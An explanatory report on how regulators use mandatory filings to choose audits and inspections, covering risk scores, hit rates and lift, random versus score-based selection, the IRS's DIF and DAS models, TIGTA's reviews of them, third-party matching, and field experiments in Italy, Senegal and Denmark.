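# How far mandatory filed reports can direct audits and inspections

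## How a filed report leads to an inspection

Regulators oversee far more people and organisations than they can examine, so most of them require filings, which are reports in a set format that the law obliges an entity to submit. They use the filings to decide where to send staff for inspections, which are direct examinations such as a tax audit, a factory visit or a review of a bank's loans. Tax authorities, workplace-safety agencies, bank supervisors and arms-control bodies all work this way, and lawmakers have begun to require filings from the companies that train the most capable AI models.

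Often only a small share of filed reports lead to an inspection. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998), a survey of the economics of the subject, reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 4.75% of individual returns in 1965 and 0.8% in 1990. It also notes that, unlike a detective, who starts from a crime and looks for a suspect, a tax official has to look for offences in a mass of mostly honest returns.

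### From the duty to file to the inspector's visit

A rule first determines who must file, usually by a threshold such as income, number of employees or balance sheet size. A standard form then fixes the fields, units and definitions, so that a computer can compare each filer's figures with other filers' and with the previous year's. When the filing arrives, software checks it for missing fields, totals that do not add up and impossible values. These checks catch careless errors but miss false figures that are complete, consistent and plausible.

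The regulator then scores or matches the filings. A risk score is a number, computed from the filing and other data, that ranks filers by how worthwhile an inspection is likely to be. In matching, the regulator compares a filed figure with an independent record of the same fact and flags any difference. Tax authorities commonly automate this step. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) cites a survey in which half of 58 national tax authorities were using risk profiles to automate case selection in 2017. An official then reads the flagged filings and drops those with an innocent explanation, such as a merger that doubled a company's revenue. Inspectors examine the rest, and the regulator uses their findings to update the score.

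Inspections can also start without a filed report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit schemes across American industries and finds that some audit every entity (nursing homes), some select at random (telecommunications equipment already on the market) and some respond to complaints (clinical trials). Complaints can contain information that no filer would volunteer, but they depend on who complains. For instance, residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad street conditions to their city.

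### Four uses of one filing

The most obvious use of a filing is to choose whom to inspect, but using it to choose what to examine may save as much labour. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article on the university's research into tax enforcement, compares two kinds of IRS audit. In random audits, officials went through a return line by line and might ask to see a marriage certificate, whereas in score-based audits, an auditor might want proof of a single capital loss.

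A filing can also help a regulator find those who never filed, though only indirectly. An entity that files nothing has no score, and a random draw from the filings will never reach it. The regulator needs to compare the list of filers with another source, such as a company register, customs records, or third-party reports, which someone else, such as an employer or a bank, files about an entity. Arms-control inspectors distinguish correctness (whether what a state declared is true) from completeness (whether it declared everything it should have), and the distinction also applies to tax and safety. Penalties can make the completeness problem worse. In the 1990s, as Andreoni and colleagues describe US law, wilful tax evasion was a felony with up to five years in prison, while failure to file was a misdemeanour with up to one, so someone with a lot to hide might reasonably have chosen not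 to file rather than file a false return.

The remaining use is deterrence. A filing forces the entity to put a statement on record, and the prospect of an inspection gives it a reason to make that statement true. How much an inspection deters depends on how the regulator conducts it, and can't be measured by counting the breaches found. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on what taxpayers reported afterwards, while audits by mail, which are cheaper, sometimes reduced compliance.

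### Base rate, hit rate and lift

Suppose 10,000 entities file reports and 500 of them are in serious breach, a base rate of 5%. The regulator has the staff for 500 inspections. If it picks filers at random, it can expect to find 25 breaches. If it picks the 500 filers with the highest scores and finds a breach at 30% of them, it finds 150. The share of inspections that find a breach is the hit rate. The lift is the hit rate of selected inspections divided by that of random ones, which here is 30% divided by 5%, or 6.

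| How the regulator uses 500 inspections | Breaches found | Hit rate | Lift | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 25 | 5% | 1 | 475 |
| All by score | 150 | 30% | 6 | 350 |
| 450 by score, 50 at random | about 137 | about 27% | about 5.5 | about 363 |
| All by a perfect score | 500 | 100% | 20 | 0 |

A lift of 6 is a large improvement, but 350 of the 500 breaches still go undetected. Among the 9,500 uninspected filers, 3.7% are in breach, not far below the 5% among all filers. A score can therefore make inspections much more productive even if it reveals little about the filers who aren't inspected. The maximum possible lift also depends on the base rate, falling from 20 when 5% of filers are in breach to 2.5 when 40% are.

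A more serious weakness of the hit rate is that it counts a trivial breach the same as a ruinous one. Suppose one filer has a 60% chance of owing an extra $1,000 and another has a 10% chance of owing an extra $100,000. A regulator that wants a high hit rate inspects the first, for an expected recovery of $600, although inspecting the second has an expected recovery of $10,000. American tax figures from around 1990 show how much the hit rate and the money recovered can differ as measures. Random audits found that about 40% of households had underpaid, so the lift in the hit rate could not have exceeded 2.5. But Andreoni and colleagues report that the average audit the IRS selected by other means produced over $5,500 in extra assessments, against $289 for a random one, a ratio of about 19. Where the concern is injury or a bank failure, the equivalent measure is expected harm averted, which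 is the probability of a breach times the damage it would do times the chance that an inspection prevents that damage.

Choosing whom to inspect by expected revenue can leave small filers unchecked, because large filers yield more per visit. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, a later paper under the same title, note that tax authorities tend to concentrate on large firms even though small ones account for much of the unpaid tax (43% in the United Kingdom). A group that expects never to be inspected has little reason to stay honest. Andreoni and colleagues think this may be why the IRS spent a modest amount on auditing low-yield groups.

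### Why some inspections should be random

A regulator that inspects only high-scoring filers cannot calculate the score's lift, which is the breach rate among inspected filers divided by the rate among all filers. Suppose 30% of its inspections find a breach. If 30% of all filers are in breach, the score is worthless, but the inspection results would not show this. The regulator can estimate the overall breach rate by also inspecting filers chosen at random.

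It takes many random inspections to estimate the base rate of breaches precisely. The standard error of an estimated share p from n random inspections is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a base rate of 5% and 50 inspections, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/50), or about 3 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 2% or 8%. There is about an 8% chance that the 50 inspections find no breach at all. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 475 random inspections, nearly the regulator's whole capacity for the year, so a small agency has to pool several years of results. The IRS, which according to Caltech's account audited 50,000 returns at random every two or three years, could measure a 5% rate to within about a tenth of a point.

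In the example, the regulator finds only about 12 fewer breaches if it selects 50 of its inspections at random instead of by score, and the loss is smaller if it gives up the 50 lowest-scoring cases on its list. Random selection also means that no filer can be sure of avoiding inspection, which is one reason arms-control inspectors sample declared items at random when they look for false declarations.

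The strongest reason for random inspections is that a score built from past inspections can keep missing breaches among filers who have never been inspected. Regulators need examples of both true and false filings to build a score, and the easiest source is the record of past inspections. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 filers belong to a trade that inspectors have never visited, and 100 of them are in breach, twice the average rate. Because the record contains no breaches from that trade, the score ranks its members low. Nobody inspects them, and the next year's record still contains no breaches from the trade. The overall hit rate may stay at 30% throughout. A random draw of 50 filers a year would include about five members of the trade annually, and after ten years would probably have found around five breaches there.

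The opposite distortion can also occur. If inspectors have visited one group often, they will have recorded more of its breaches, and a model that treats every uninspected filer as compliant will rate that group as worse than it is. The IRS avoided both errors by building its score from the random audits. But an auditor who fails to find hidden income records the return as correct, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that the random audits missed potentially significant amounts, especially of income that no third party reports.

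### Filers who respond to the rule

Economists have long assumed that filers consider how the regulator will use their reports, which the arithmetic above leaves out. In a well-known model from 1972, which Andreoni and colleagues describe, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide by weighing the tax saved against the penalty and the chance of an audit, but that chance is the same whatever income the taxpayer reports. In the 1980s economists began to study audit rules that depend on the report itself. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which a tax authority audits only people whose reported income is below a set level. They proved that the cut-off rule is never worse than random auditing and can be better.

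The mechanism is clearest for a filer who cares only about average gains and losses. Let θ be the penalty for each dollar of unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself, and p the chance of an audit. Hiding a dollar of tax gains a dollar if there is no audit and loses θ dollars if there is one. The expected gain is (1 − p) − pθ, which is zero when p = 1/(1 + θ). If the penalty is twice the unpaid tax, an audit chance of one in three is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. The authority announces a cut-off income, audits a fraction 1/(1 + θ) of the reports below it, and audits none at or above it. People whose true income is below the cut-off gain nothing on average by lying and report honestly. People whose true income is above it report exactly the cut-off, since doing so carries no risk of an audit.

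Andreoni and colleagues consider a case where incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000, the tax rate is 30%, the penalty is double the unpaid tax, an audit costs $500, and the budget covers audits of a fifth of returns. Auditing a third of the reports below $32,000 uses up that budget, since 60% of filers earn less than that. (They give the cut-off as $36,000, but only $32,000 fits their budget and revenue figure.) The authority nets $8,420 per return. If it instead announced that it would audit the same number of returns at random, each filer would face a one-in-five chance of an audit, which is too low to deter underreporting. On the same assumptions, everyone would then report $20,000, and the authority would net $7,700 per return.

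In the better result, every person the authority audits has told the truth, so its hit rate is zero. The audits raise revenue by deterring filers from reporting less. But once the returns are in, the authority has no financial reason to carry out audits that it knows will find nothing. If filers expect it to cancel them, they will under-report and the scheme will fail. The authority must therefore be able to commit to the audits in advance. Without commitment, Andreoni and colleagues' simulation gives net revenue of $7,520, more than a tenth less than with it. In the simplest version of the game without commitment, every filer understates income by the same amount, just enough that the recovery from an audit would cover the audit's cost.

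One proposed way to obtain commitment is to pay the tax agency in proportion to the fines it collects, giving it a reason to pursue anyone who departs from the expected pattern. Past schemes of this kind led to corruption.

Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off model describes real tax systems poorly. It predicts that audits find no cheating, when they find plenty. It assumes that filers know the rule, but most agencies guard their selection methods closely, and surveys show that taxpayers have only a rough idea of their chances of being audited. It also reduces the form to a single number and leaves out the time and worry that audits impose on honest people. Still, many tax agencies apparently do set cut-offs and concentrate on the returns below them.

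Italy went further and told filers where the cut-off was. Under its Sector Studies, a scheme for small businesses and the self-employed, free software calculated the revenue the tax agency expected from a firm, given its costs, staff and premises. The firm saw this figure before it filed, and if it declared at least that much, it was exempt from audits under the scheme. Di Gregorio and colleagues studied more than 26 million of these filings from 2007 to 2016. Firms clustered at the threshold, as the theory predicts, with between nine and ten times as many filings just above it as a smooth distribution would contain. From 2011 the government widened the gap in audit risk between firms above and below the threshold, one group of sectors after another. Firms already above it became relatively less compliant and firms below it relatively more compliant, and average reported profits in the affected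 sectors rose by 16.2% over six years. This is good evidence that a sharper published threshold brought in more than a weaker one. The further conclusion that a published rule works better than a secret one rests on the researchers' model, because Italy never ran a secret rule alongside for comparison.

### Inspecting past offenders more often

Filers also respond to how an inspection will affect them later. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms seemed to comply widely with environmental regulations although inspections were rare and fines small. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes his explanation, in which the regulator sorts firms into an ordinary group and a target group that faces more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught in violation moves to the target group and can leave only after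 an inspection finds it in compliance.

A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose the maximum fine is $10,000. In the ordinary group, the regulator inspects each firm with a 10% chance per period and moves violators to the target group without fining them. In the target group, it inspects with a 20% chance, fines violators the full amount and returns firms that pass to the ordinary group. The expected fine in the target group is therefore $2,000 per period, and a firm that considered only the current period would spend no more than that on compliance. A firm that also considers the benefit of leaving the target group, and values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, would spend up to about $4,600 according to Friesen's formula, more than twice the expected fine.

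The regulator gets partial compliance. A firm whose costs fall between the two groups' thresholds complies while it is in the target group and violates again once it is out. With these numbers, it complies a third of the time. Friesen shows that targeting offers no advantage if the goal is full compliance, because the target group is no threat to a firm that always complies. She also shows that a regulator can economise further by moving firms into the target group at random and never inspecting the ordinary group, although this becomes impossible when compliance is expensive or the desired rate is high. Her result assumes that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs. Where firms differ, past violations help identify which ones are likely to offend again, and random entry does not use that information.

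Under the American Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency designates serious and repeat offenders as high-priority violators, who face more frequent inspections and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) fitted a model of plants' investment decisions to more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants. The published version estimates that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to hold the damage constant. These figures come from simulations of a policy that nobody has tried, and they depend on the model's account of how plants weigh future penalties. Still, the effects are large enough that an inspection record looks like a valuable supplement to the filing itself.

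### Figures that others also hold

How much a regulator needs risk scores to choose whom to inspect depends on who else knows the reported figures. A shopkeeper may be the only person who knows the shop's cash takings. The regulator can then only judge whether the reported figure is plausible by comparing it with those of similar shops, as a risk score does, and a shopkeeper who knows which figures look plausible can report one of those. An employee's wages also appear in the employer's books. If both must report them, a difference between the two filings is direct evidence of an error or a lie, and the regulator can find it without statistics.

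Cross-checks also make it easier for an agency to commit to audits in advance. According to Caltech, of the IRS's programmes, computer matching of tax returns with employers' reports came closest to a binding promise, because everyone knew that reporting lower wages than the employer did would trigger an audit. Louis Wilde, who was by then working on models in which the IRS cannot make such commitments, concluded that it should remove taxpayers' opportunities to act strategically instead of trying to improve its own strategy.

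That remedy covers only the lines that someone else reports, and it fails if the other party profits from the same lie, as a customer does when paying cash for a discount. A filer can also adjust a line that nobody checks. Di Gregorio and Paradisi note that a firm that has to declare more revenue may declare higher costs and owe the same tax. In the Italian filings, clustering at the threshold was heaviest in sectors that sell to final consumers, where no business customer keeps a matching record of the sale.

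## US tax returns scored for audit

When no employer or bank separately reports a figure on a tax return, the IRS has to judge the return by its contents. The agency has scored individuals' returns by computer since 1969, using a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF). Since 1999 it has used a separate model, the Discriminant Analysis System (DAS), for corporations with assets of $10 million or more. Both use the same statistical idea, but the IRS builds DIF from random audits and DAS from past corporate audits, which are not a random sample.

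### Scoring individuals

Discriminant analysis starts from returns that officials have already audited. Statisticians divide them into those that needed correcting and those that did not, then look for the lines on the form, or combinations of lines, that differ most between the two groups. For example, if travel costs are usually about 5% of receipts on builders' accurate returns and 20% on their inaccurate ones, a builder's new return showing 18% would score highly. The IRS's real formulas combine many such signals and are secret.

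The audited returns used for DIF come from the National Research Program (NRP), random audits that the IRS uses to measure how well taxpayers comply. DIF accounts for only part of the audit workload. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that about 29% of the field audits the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023 began with a DIF score. That share varies widely from year to year. In another audit, TIGTA found that returns chosen through the division's targeted compliance projects were more productive than those chosen by DIF.

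High-scoring returns go on to classification, where the items to audit, if any, are chosen. IRS employees used to do this by hand, and different employees reached different decisions about the same returns. A machine-learning model now does it. The model calculates an expected amount for every completed line, compares it with the reported amount, and passes the three most doubtful issues to the auditor, who can ignore them. The IRS tested the model against manual classification in a controlled trial before adopting it. The IRS estimates that moving 14 employees from classification to audit work will produce about $26 million a year in additional assessments.

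The IRS has also tested a second model, which would choose which returns to audit. In a pilot, the returns it chose were expected to yield more tax per hour of audit work but also to have a higher no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any correction to the return. By the time of TIGTA's 2025 audit, managers had not decided whether to use the model. They would first have to decide whether the additional tax per hour matters more than the higher no-change rate.

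That decision also affects who gets audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) compared audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers. Tax returns do not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, even though it does not consider race when selecting returns. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS selects most audits of those claims with a system other than DIF, so the gap does not measure DIF itself.

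Elzayn and colleagues used the NRP's random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. When they selected returns with the most underreported tax, Black taxpayers were not audited at higher rates than others. The audit rate of Black taxpayers rose when they selected for a low no-change rate, or for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax. A plausible reason is that mistakes in credit claims are common and easy to establish but involve modest sums, whereas a business owner's return may understate tax by a large amount and take weeks to check. These are simulations, and random audits miss some hidden income, but the results still show that a seemingly technical choice of target can shift the burden of audits from one group to another.

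### How well the corporate score ranked its cases

DAS consists of five formulas. Four cover corporations with assets of $10 million to $50 million, $50 million to $100 million, $100 million to $250 million, and $250 million or more. The fifth generally covers the largest companies in each industry. After scoring the returns, the IRS ranks them within each size class and divides them into six bands. The top 10% go into band 1, the next 15% into band 2, and so on down to band 6, which should contain the safest returns.

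The fullest public test of the system is a 2020 report by the inspector general's office (TIGTA), *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates*. From fiscal 2015 to 2018, the IRS closed audits on 10,755 DAS returns in the six bands, and the report covers all of them. Of these audits, 47% ended with no change. In another 12%, auditors corrected something but no additional tax resulted.

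The system had selected 7,831 of the returns, and about 55% of these ended with no change. Most of the others were the same companies' returns for earlier or later years, which examiners had added to a case. TIGTA objected to adding returns when the audit of the first one had found nothing to change. It traced 315 of the added no-change returns back to the original return in the case, and 74% of those originals had also ended with no change.

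Audits that ended with no change took nearly as long as productive ones: 44% lasted 200 hours or more, compared with 51% of audits in which the company agreed to a change. TIGTA put the cost of the hours beyond 200 at $22.7 million over the four years. When the IRS asked staff why so many audits found nothing, they most often blamed poor case assignment, a flawed risk assessment and too little time to work cases properly. A rushed auditor may close a case with no change even though the return is wrong, so the no-change figures may include some incorrect returns.

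The score could still have been good despite a no-change rate of 47%. If four in five large corporations filed correct returns, finding an error in 53% of audits would be a lift of more than 2.6. TIGTA had no random sample of corporate audits to compare with, so the lift is unknown. The next best evidence is whether audits in the high bands had better results than those in the low bands. The table gives TIGTA's results for the six size classes that made up nearly all the audits. Each cell gives the no-change rate, then the average additional tax per return, net of refunds, in thousands of dollars.

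| Corporation's assets | Audits | Band 1 (highest scores) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Band 6 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m to $50m | 3,479 | 47%; 117 | 44%; 105 | 40%; 99 | 39%; 64 | 40%; 99 | 41%; 26 |
| $50m to $100m | 2,382 | 53%; 106 | 56%; 70 | 53%; 67 | 51%; 149 | 61%; 11 | 52%; 20 |
| $100m to $250m | 2,249 | 47%; 89 | 48%; 867 | 54%; 71 | 58%; 97 | 58%; 69 | 60%; 44 |
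| $250m to $500m | 1,106 | 37%; 1,768 | 47%; 97 | 46%; 288 | 49%; 168 | 58%; 99 | 55%; −72 |
| $500m to $1bn | 720 | 30%; 103 | 34%; 240 | 45%; 380 | 44%; 423 | 56%; 513 | 41%; 26 |
| $1bn to $5bn | 664 | 20%; 1,188 | 38%; 508 | 35%; 1,016 | 43%; 82 | 52%; 1,441 | 40%; 629 |
| All classes | 10,755 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 54% | 49% |

Across all classes, the hit rate was 56% in the top band and 51% in the bottom one, a very small difference for a ranking system. TIGTA stressed that the no-change rate rose steadily from band to band in only one size class, $100 million to $250 million. But above $250 million, the top band did clearly better than the others. The score was weakest among smaller corporations, which accounted for three-quarters of the audits. In the smallest class, the top band had the highest no-change rate.

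However, the top band of the same class brought in the most tax per return, more than four times as much as the bottom band. The opposite happened between $500 million and $1 billion, where the top band had the fewest fruitless audits but one of the lowest yields. The version of DAS in force from 2016 aimed first at tax per audit and only second at a low no-change rate, so it is unfair to judge it by the no-change rate alone. But tax per return did not rise consistently from the bottom band to the top either. Some of that is chance, since one very large assessment can raise a whole band's average, as may have happened in band 2 of the $100 million to $250 million class.

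The comparison may also understate how useful the score is, because the IRS did not choose at random which low-scoring returns to audit. If staff had reasons to suspect those particular companies, the low bands would look riskier than they are. The agency also did not follow its ranking closely. TIGTA's counts imply that only about 43% of the audits came from the top two bands, which contain the highest-scoring quarter of returns.

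### Two disputes about what counts as a result

Some audits end with the IRS owing the company money. In the smallest size class, the 807 audits in the top band produced $105.0 million in extra tax and $10.3 million in refunds. TIGTA subtracted the refunds and got an average of $117,421 per return. In its routine monitoring, the IRS counts every refund as zero, which raises the average to $130,125. The IRS said this was consistent with how its other divisions report, and that it uses the true amounts when it builds the model. TIGTA's method is better, because a score meant to find underpaid tax has failed when the audit ends in a refund, and recording that refund as zero hides the failure from the people who monitor the score.

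DAS learns from completed audits, some of which cover a whole return while others check a single issue as part of a campaign. The team revising DAS treated every audit as a full account of the company's compliance, so a company that passed a check on one item was classed as compliant whatever else its return contained. The team acknowledged that such an audit might have missed ten other issues and accepted the risk. TIGTA recommended weighting audits by their breadth. The IRS refused, arguing that DAS only needs to separate the general characteristics of compliant and non-compliant companies. But campaigns select companies with particular features, so the mislabelled returns probably have features in common too. This weakens the IRS's defence, which would hold if narrow audits were spread evenly across companies.

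The examples were also old. The team built the new formulas from returns for 2006 and 2007 and tested them on returns for 2010 and 2011. A return for 2011 reaches the IRS in 2012, its audit typically begins in 2013 and ends by 2017, and the results become available for analysis in 2018. TIGTA suggested also testing the formulas on recent returns whose audits had ended with no change, since a formula that scored those returns highly would need more work. The IRS declined, arguing that a partial set of recent cases would add little. Audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, so early results from any tax year make the selection look worse than it was. This may explain part of an apparent decline in DAS, whose no-change rate rose from 32% for returns scored before June 2013 to 53% for those scored from 2016.

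Doubts about the research behind DAS date from its beginnings. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Large Corporate Examination Results* (2000) advised the IRS to delay the next phase of the project until it resolved problems in the research methods.

### Models that do not learn from past audits

The IRS released a revised DAS in April 2020, this time prioritizing a low no-change rate over tax per audit. In March 2021 it introduced another model, the Line Anomaly Recommender, for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. The newer model replaced DAS only for choosing returns used to train new auditors.

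The Line Anomaly Recommender estimates what each line of a return should be, given the other lines and the returns of similar companies. The further the reported figures are from the estimates, the higher the score. It needs no audit results, so it avoids the six-year delay and the mislabelled examples. However, it can pick out unusual returns that are correct and miss false ones that look ordinary. Human classifiers therefore review the returns it picks out, without seeing the scores. The IRS checked the model against past audits before using it but ran no randomised trial, and in 2025 TIGTA reported that the division had no data on the results of the model's audits.

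Results do exist for a related model aimed at large partnerships. A partnership pays no income tax itself but passes its profits and losses to its partners, which may be other partnerships, so auditors can struggle to trace income to whoever owes tax on it. The IRS started with 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 that showed assets over $10 million and identified 1,617 of the largest. It used a machine-learning model to look for anomalies, specialists gave their view of the main risks, and staff reviewed 150 returns. They chose 78 for audit and added related partnerships to bring the total to 82, with average assets above $10 billion.

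By the end of 2025, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them with no change. That 92% no-change rate is about twice the 47% rate for partnerships in general in tax year 2021. The rate will almost certainly fall, because audits that find nothing close first, but it will still be at least 40% even if every remaining audit finds an error. Such audits can still be worth the money, since TIGTA cites a study that put the return at $20 for every dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships.

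The IRS ran the model only once, so it never scored 2,204 returns filed after February 2023, a gap that a filer could exploit. A partnership whose accounting year ends later than December could have gone unscored simply because of its filing date. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the IRS sample partnership returns that the models had not flagged as risky. In response, the IRS had specialists review a sample. Specialists can notice warning signs that the models missed, but only an audit can establish whether the figures are true.

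### Flagged returns and missing auditors

A much simpler check produced clearer warnings than any of these models. A partnership's closing balance sheet should match its opening balance sheet for the next year, and the partnership must attach an explanation if it does not. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets did not match. It accepted 138 replies and rejected 182, and 163 partnerships did not answer. The IRS audited none of the 345 partnerships whose discrepancies remained unexplained. Two rounds of review had taken months, the agency generally has only three years from filing to finish an audit, and it wanted the staff for other work. TIGTA considered the lack of audits unfair to the partnerships that had replied.

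The number of large partnerships has also grown much faster than the capacity to audit them. Returns showing assets of $10 million or more rose from 140,577 for 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. The agency had planned to raise the share to 1% by tax year 2026, using money Congress granted in 2022 and has since largely withdrawn.

The number of IRS staff working on audits and collection fell along with funding, from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reported that the losses included about a third of revenue agents, who carry out the most complex audits, and 28% of staff in the division for large businesses.

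The IRS began 6,709 partnership audits in fiscal 2023, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Most of the fall came in fiscal 2024, before the staff cuts, when the agency was hiring. TIGTA attributed the overall decline to a reorganisation, staff moves, training delays and the later cuts.

Corporate audits have held up better. The IRS closed 7,495 in fiscal 2025, down from 10,425 two years earlier, and recommended $12.0 billion in additional tax, down from $18.5 billion. These figures come from *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026), an analysis of IRS data by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Audits of companies with assets of $20 billion or more rose from 180 to 281 over the same period and accounted for 72% of the additional corporate tax recommended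 in 2025. The IRS may never collect much of this money, since companies disputed $8.7 billion of the $12.0 billion. The totals also leave out no-change rates and do not separate DAS cases from others, so they can't show whether the 2020 revision improved selection.

In principle, an agency's hit rate should rise when it has fewer auditors, because it can drop its least promising cases first. This works only if its score ranks cases well, and improving the score also takes staff. In 2025, the IRS agreed to feed audit results back into its models and measure the models' performance, but only as far as staffing allowed.

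### Algorithms and inspectors in Senegal

None of the American evidence directly compares a score with the judgement of experienced officials. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, makes that comparison in Senegal. Tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme in their usual way, and the other half came from a transparent risk-scoring algorithm that used newly digitised data. An earlier version of the paper, *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), argues that inspectors may know things about local firms that no filing contains, while a data-driven method may reduce human error and make officials easier to hold to account.

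Audits chosen by the algorithm were 18 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 89% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Bachas and colleagues report smaller differences in another version of the abstract, of 17 points in completed audits and 47% in detected evasion.

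The experiment tested a simple score in a country with little data, so it does not show that inspectors would beat a model built on decades of random American audits. It is also hard to separate how well the algorithm chose cases from how staff handled them. Inspectors may have put less effort into cases they had not picked, and even a well-chosen case yields nothing if the audit never takes place. An agency that adopts a score has to consider this possible reluctance as well as the accuracy of the ranking.

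Evidence from a larger group of countries is more favourable to scoring but weaker. Eberhartinger, Safaei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Risk-based Tax Audit Strategies Rewarded?*, found that companies tend to avoid less tax where the authorities select audits by risk. But governments that adopt risk scoring may also have better-paid officials, more digital records and stronger courts, any of which could discourage avoidance. Tax avoidance also includes legal arrangements that an audit would not change. A more convincing test would follow companies as their country changed its audit method and compare them with companies in countries that changed later, much as the Italian study did with sectors of one economy.

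## Tax returns matched against reports from third parties

A high score shows only that a return looks unusual. Matching starts from better evidence, a difference between the return and what an employer, a bank or a business customer reported about the same payment. (Some proposals for overseeing AI development would give cloud providers a similar reporting role.)

For individual Americans, the IRS looks for such differences with its Automated Underreporter system. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, a tax examiner reviews each return the software flags. If the discrepancy is real, the IRS sends the taxpayer a CP2000 notice proposing a correction, which may mean more tax or a refund. The IRS (2019) said in a fact sheet that the notice is not a formal audit and that taxpayers should usually reply within 30 days.

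### From a mismatch to a letter

The IRS also checks employers by comparing two reports that each must file. An employer sends the Social Security Administration a Form W-2 for every employee, showing the year's wages and the tax withheld from them. It also reports its total wages and withholding to the IRS on an employment tax return. Since the employer fills in both, the W-2 is not strictly a third-party report here. But the employee gets a copy, and the wages on it count towards the employee's Social Security pension, so an employer that wants to keep some of the withheld tax runs less risk by understating the amounts on the return than those on the W-2s.

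TIGTA's *Case Selection Processes Result in Billions of Dollars in Potential Employer Underreported Tax...* (2017) gives a hypothetical example in which an employer reports wages of $93,000 on its tax return, but its W-2s add up to $130,000. The IRS first checks that the employer's identification number and the first four letters of its name match its own records, because otherwise it can't tell which return to compare. The software then calculates the tax on the $37,000 difference, which is $4,588 in Social Security tax at 12.4% and $1,073 in Medicare tax at 2.9%. The W-2s also show $13,000 of income tax withheld from employees, against $9,000 on the return, so the employer appears to owe another $4,000, for a total of $9,661.

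If the total is below a set tolerance, the IRS takes no further action. Otherwise it adds the case to a list of discrepancies, and in simpler cases it can send the employer an automated letter. The IRS starts working through the list about two years after the tax year, to leave time for late and corrected forms. For 2013, the software compared the records of 10.5 million employers and found 6.6% of them out of balance.

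Matching can also reveal employers that filed no employment tax return, but only if they sent in W-2s. TIGTA counted 63,477 apparent cases for 2013, with more than $2.9 billion in potential tax.

### Misreporting by visibility

The IRS classifies income by how "visible" it is, meaning how much of it third parties report. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives a misreporting rate for each category, calculated as understatements minus overstatements, divided by the income that people should have reported. The rate is 1% for wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. It is 6% for income that third parties report but do not withhold tax from, such as interest, dividends and pensions. It is 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as a sole trader's profits.

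The IRS projects that individuals understated their income tax for 2022 by $381 billion. Wages accounted for $9 billion of this and income subject to little or no third-party reporting for $179 billion, although Americans earn far more in wages.

These figures are the latest available, but the IRS took the misreporting rates from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and assumed that they had not changed since. An update was due in the autumn of 2025. Barry Johnson, formerly the IRS's chief data officer, criticised its postponement in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The update had still not appeared in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The 55% is less certain than the 1% because it includes a statistical allowance for income that auditors failed to find.

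The contrast between 1% and 55% does not by itself prove that outside reporting makes people honest. Sole traders may differ from employees in temperament, and they calculate their profit from hundreds of receipts and bills, which leaves more room for innocent mistakes.

### Random audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

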